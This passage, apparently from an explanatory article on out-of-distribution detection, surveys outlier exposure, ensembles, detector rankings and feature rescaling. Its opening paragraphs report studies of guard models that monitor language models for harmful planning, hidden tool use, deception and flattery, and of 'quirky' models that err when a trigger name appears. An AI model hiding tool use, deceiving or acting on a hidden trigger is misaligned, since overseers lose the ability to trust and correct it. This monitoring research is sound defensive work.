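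More varied training data helped guard models detect some kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues trained the models on the original data plus six of the seven new kinds, then tested them on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B and no OOD detector, recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on reasoning that plans harm and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool use. Recall on insecure code reached only 1.9%.

Some of these gains could come from the similarity between test sets, as with the two kinds of deception about tools. To check this, the researchers trained six separate guard models, each on only one extra kind of misbehaviour, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. These models caught 58.4% of the reasoning that plans harm and 23.5% of the hidden tool use, well below the single model trained on varied data. The two approaches were level on flattery, and the separate models did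 better on jailbreaks. The comparison gives the separate models an advantage, because each can raise false alarms on a different 1% of safe conversations. Variety itself therefore seems to help, but not for every kind of misbehaviour.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported similarly uneven results in 2025 from experiments with "quirky" language models. These models answer questions normally when one name appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when another name does. The researchers fitted detectors to the models' internal activations in the normal cases, then tested whether they could flag the cases with the other name. Some detectors separated the two groups very well on particular tasks, but none worked on every task and model.

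## What helps when higher accuracy does not?

Guard models caught more of some new kinds of misbehaviour after training on other kinds. Outlier exposure applies the same idea to image classifiers by training them to make low-confidence predictions on a set of outlier images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed it in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* in 2018.

### Training on outliers

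Li and colleagues write the loss as

loss = average of CE(f(x), y) over ID images + α · average of CE(f(x′), uniform) over outliers

CE is the cross-entropy loss, f(x) is the network's output, and α sets how much the outliers count. The uniform target gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K.

With the second term, the network can lower its loss by using features that don't help it separate the ID classes. The invented classifier A, for example, ignored straight edges and classified an airplane as a dog with 99.8% confidence. If that airplane is in the outlier set, its penalty is about 3.0, compared with 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction. Training can lower the penalty by putting a negative weight on edges, which turns classifier A into classifier B.

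Classifier B still fails on other airplanes. A blunt-nosed one, with a snout value of 1 and an edges value of 6, gets a gap of 3 · (1 − 3) − 6 = −12, so classifier B is more than 99.99% confident that it is a cat, compared with 99.8% for classifier A. A network with more features could handle both airplanes, but only if the outlier set included examples that trained it to do so.

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.5 and the standard outlier set TIN-597. They compared it with an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, using three random seeds for each. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six sets of new-class images. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because digits look unlike the photographs in the outlier set.

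The improvement came with a drop in accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and a drop of over 10% on images with a covariate shift. The shifted images came from STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other collections of the same kinds of object, and from CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the training target, which lowers the network's confidence on a large and varied set of inputs.

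The choice of outliers may also have contributed to the loss of accuracy. TIN-597, STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, so the network could have learned to be unsure about any picture that looks like one. But that would not explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. The experiment used one small network, one outlier set and one value of α, and a smaller α might have reduced accuracy less.

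### A class for everything else

A classifier trained with outlier exposure still has no output for inputs that belong to none of its classes. An alternative is to add one, so that a cat-and-dog classifier has the classes cat, dog and other. Li and colleagues call this the most natural way to correct the mismatch between classification and detection.

Suppose a fraction r of the training images are outliers. Let p be the density of ID images and q the density of the training outliers. With unlimited data, the ideal output for the extra class is

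P(other | x) = r · q(x) / [(1 − r) · p(x) + r · q(x)]

This depends on x only through the ratio p(x) / q(x), so the extra class amounts to a likelihood-ratio detector that uses the training outliers to represent all OOD inputs. If an image resembles neither the ID images nor the training outliers, both densities are close to zero and the training data hardly constrain the detector's output.

In a deliberately small example, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an extra "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. They tested it on the remaining 96 classes. The extra class worked well for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

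They measured resemblance by using BERT, a language model, to compare class names, which is only a rough guide to how similar the pictures look. For example, "mouse" could count as close to "keyboard" because of computer mice, although the CIFAR-100 class shows the animal. They also used only two outlier classes, and a more varied set would presumably cover more new objects. But a developer can't collect examples of every unfamiliar object in advance. Li and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which will certainly meet unfamiliar objects, but different ones each time.

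The negative names used with vision-language models apply the same remedy in words, and they also worked best when they resembled the new objects.

### Ensembles and uncertainty about the model

Another approach is to measure how much the answer varies between networks trained on the same data. Several networks trained on the same images of cats and dogs should agree about a new cat, but they may disagree about an airplane because nothing in the training data determines how to classify it.

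Uncertainty of this kind, which more data would remove, is called epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the inputs themselves, as when a picture shows both a cat and a dog, and more data would not remove it. To measure the two separately, Bayesian methods use a probability distribution over the network's weights Θ instead of a single set of weights. An ensemble approximates this distribution with a handful of separately trained networks. The total uncertainty about the label Y then splits exactly:

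H(average prediction) = average of H(prediction) + I(Y; Θ)

The entropy H measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes. The average of H is the aleatoric part. The mutual information I(Y; Θ) is the epistemic part, which measures how much the networks disagree. The table gives an invented example with two networks, in bits.

| Input | Probability of "cat", networks 1 and 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
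|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 99%, 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Cat and dog on one sofa | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Airplane, networks disagree | 99%, 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Airplane, networks agree | 1%, 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Epistemic uncertainty can correct one of the errors of logit-based scores. The sofa picture and the first airplane have the same average prediction, so MSP gives them the same score, but only the airplane has high epistemic uncertainty. This doesn't help if both networks make the same confident mistake, because the epistemic uncertainty is then as low for the airplane in the last row as for the cat.

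Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about labels. As in-distribution data accumulate, the distribution over the weights narrows until only one set of weights remains plausible and the epistemic uncertainty disappears. An airplane would still be out of distribution, so epistemic uncertainty can't be the same thing as being out of distribution.

They illustrated this with features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K. They trained a single layer on these fixed features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and represented the layer's plausible weights with a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights. As they added training data, the Gaussian narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary layer with a single set of weights.

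The argument depends on ID data eventually determining every weight, which need not happen. In the cat-and-dog example, the edges feature is zero in every training image, so ID data provide no information about its weight. A Bayesian classifier would remain uncertain about that weight, and therefore about airplanes, however many cats and dogs it was trained on. An ensemble trained with weight decay would lose this advantage, because the weight would shrink to zero in every network and they would all classify the airplane as a dog. Neither method would detect a new animal with a long snout and no straight edges.

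The experiment also kept the features fixed. Training a whole network on more data can improve its features too, which probably explains why detection on ICONIC-444 got better, not worse, with more training images.

The case for ensembles is strongest when ID data are scarce, because plausible networks differ most then. In Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiment, which had little training data, an ensemble raised AUROC by one point. Li and colleagues therefore urge caution about these methods mainly when ID data are plentiful. Scarce data are only one obstacle to detection. In the earlier example with two Gaussians, scarcity lowered AUROC much less than not knowing the OOD distribution did.

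### Matching the detector to the network

Broader pretraining and AugDelete, which retrains the model's last layer, both change the base model. Choosing a different detector leaves the model unchanged and takes much less work. Krumpl and colleagues ranked 21 detectors from 1 (best) to 21 by average AUROC on each of their 56 ResNet-50s, then averaged each detector's ranks across the models.

SCALE had the best average rank, at 5.15, and GRAM, a method from 2020, had 6.54. SCALE's lead over GRAM is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (4.08 to 6.22 and 5.84 to 7.24). NNGuide, ASH and fDBD, which uses an image's distance from the boundaries between classes, also ranked near the top. MSP, KLM and temperature scaling ranked much lower.

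The methods also differ in consistency, which the averages don't show. SCALE, ASH and ReAct work well with the original training recipe but poorly with some others. GRAM and fDBD were more consistent, with AUROCs on average only 1.7 and 2.2 points below their results on the baseline network.

GRAM multiplies pairs of features together at many layers of the network and records the range of the products for each class in the training data. It flags an image whose products fall outside the usual range. A new training recipe may change all the features, but GRAM measures its ranges on the network trained with that recipe, so it depends less on the size of the features. Krumpl and colleagues recommend the top benchmark detectors for networks with ordinary training, and more consistent ones, such as GRAM or nearest-neighbour distance, for networks with more elaborate recipes.

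A detection method that performs consistently across networks can still do poorly on a particular task. GRAM accepted most of the blanched peanuts in the almond test, and it can't predict the classifier's mistakes. A developer usually deploys one network, so testing that network matters more than an average over 56 others.

The amount of training data can also change which detector is best. Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. One detector was ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before computing MSP. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs when the networks trained on all the ID data, but on only 3 when they trained on 10% of it.

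Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. With 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 separate entries, but a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is only 5,000 images. They designed a simpler score that averages squared distances to training images and needs no covariance matrix. It beat the Mahalanobis score on four pairs with the full data and on ten with the reduced data.

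Combining detectors does not reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis score and MSP on a common scale and added them. The sum improved detection on Textures for some models, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a new object has the same features as a familiar one, neither score nor their sum can detect it.

### Rescaling the features

A small change to a detector can help more than several points of model accuracy. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) investigates why the Mahalanobis score works very well on some ImageNet models and badly on others.

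With a thousand or so features, the score's assumption of Gaussian clouds implies that the feature vectors of a class should all have nearly the same length, close to

√(tr C + ‖μ‖²)

where tr C is the total variance of the features and μ is the centre of the class. In SwinV2-B, an accurate vision transformer, the lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them.

Because of this variation, the Mahalanobis detector systematically treats images with short feature vectors as familiar, whatever they show. If a feature vector h is close to zero, its squared Mahalanobis distance from a class centre μᵢ is close to μᵢᵀ C⁻¹ μᵢ, which is small for classes whose own feature vectors are short. In SwinV2-B, many of the new-class images had short vectors, and the detector accepted them. The maximum logit tends to fall as h gets shorter, so a detector that uses it is more likely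 to reject such images.

The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length, h / ‖h‖, before computing the class centres, the covariance matrix and the distances. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 ImageNet models and averaged FPR@95 over five OOD sets. The table shows some of the results. SupCon and augreg are training recipes.

| Base model | ID accuracy (%) | FPR@95, plain Mahalanobis (%) | FPR@95, rescaled features (%) |
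|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-L | 90.1 | 19.7 | 17.7 |
| SwinV2-B | 87.1 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 84.5 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 78.7 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| Average of all 44 | 84.4 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

SwinV2-B is 2.6 points more accurate than this ViT-B, but its FPR@95 is almost 16 points higher with the plain score. With rescaled features, its FPR@95 is slightly lower than ViT-B's. SwinV2-B had seemed a much worse detector mainly because its features did not suit the plain score.

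Rescaling the features also removed failures on artificial images such as noise and solid colours. With the plain score, SwinV2-B failed to flag more than a tenth of the images in 10 of 17 tests, and a transformer based on CLIP did so in 14 of the 17. With rescaled features, both models passed every test. Images with little variation produce small features, which gave them plain scores similar to those of familiar images.

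Three of the 44 models, a ResNet-50 and two transformers trained with augreg, got worse with rescaling. The feature lengths in the two transformers already roughly fit the Gaussian assumption, so rescaling had little to correct. Rescaling also doesn't add information that the features lack. The best supervised combination on Fi-ImageNet-1k used rescaled features and still missed most of the OOD images.

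### Testing detectors more realistically

Researchers often test a new detector on one ResNet-50. Müller and Hein found that rescaling improved detection in 41 of their 44 models, but they would have concluded that it makes detection worse if they had tested only one ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues call for testing detectors on several base models with a wide range of training recipes.

Studies should also report AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did, along with the classifier's accuracy. Readers can then work out how much of a difference in AUROC comes from the classifier making fewer mistakes.

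The OOD images matter at least as much as the choice of base models. Tajwar and colleagues found that none of their detectors was best on all 16 pairs of datasets, even when they tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on OOD examples. They think "OOD detection" is too broad a problem to have one best method and suggest studying narrower problems. Two such problems are detecting a class withheld from training and detecting unfamiliar corruptions of familiar classes.

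A realistic test for an almond-sorting plant would use peanuts, shells and stones photographed on the same machine as the almonds, in roughly the proportions that occur at the plant. Testing with handwritten digits would be a poor measure of how well the system sorts almonds. The training set should also be as large as the one the plant will use, because the ranking changed with less data.

If a developer uses some OOD images to choose a detector's settings, the final test needs different ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took 12 ImageNet classes as OOD, used six to choose settings and kept the other six for the test. Even this split may overstate how well a detector will work if all 12 classes come from the same source and the OOD images in actual use come from elsewhere.

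### Adapt to a change or flag it?

A hospital that buys a new scanner wants its classifier to keep working on the new scans and to flag a disease that was absent from its training data. Li and colleagues argue that developers should decide, for each kind of change, whether a model should adapt to it or flag it, because improving one ability can damage the other.

Much of network design aims at generalisation. Convolutional networks respond in a similar way wherever an object appears in the picture, and training on altered images makes a network insensitive to changes in colour or sharpness. This should help when the goal is to flag only new classes, since blurry photos of known classes, such as dogs, will cause fewer false alarms. But the same network will be poor at detecting a dirty lens or a faulty scanner, because it has been trained to ignore the changes these faults cause in the image.

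A separate detector can avoid this conflict. The EEG system described earlier used one model to classify recordings and another to check for distortions, so the checking could not reduce the classifier's accuracy. This approach requires training and maintaining a second model, and someone still has to decide which changes should raise an alarm. A scanner setting should raise one only if it ruins the predictions, but the head-and-neck cancer study found that such settings can be as hard to detect as those that leave the predictions intact.

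A model that must both detect new classes and recognize familiar objects under new conditions should be tested on both. A test on new classes alone would have made Li and colleagues' network with outlier exposure look like a clear improvement, without revealing its loss of accuracy on shifted images.
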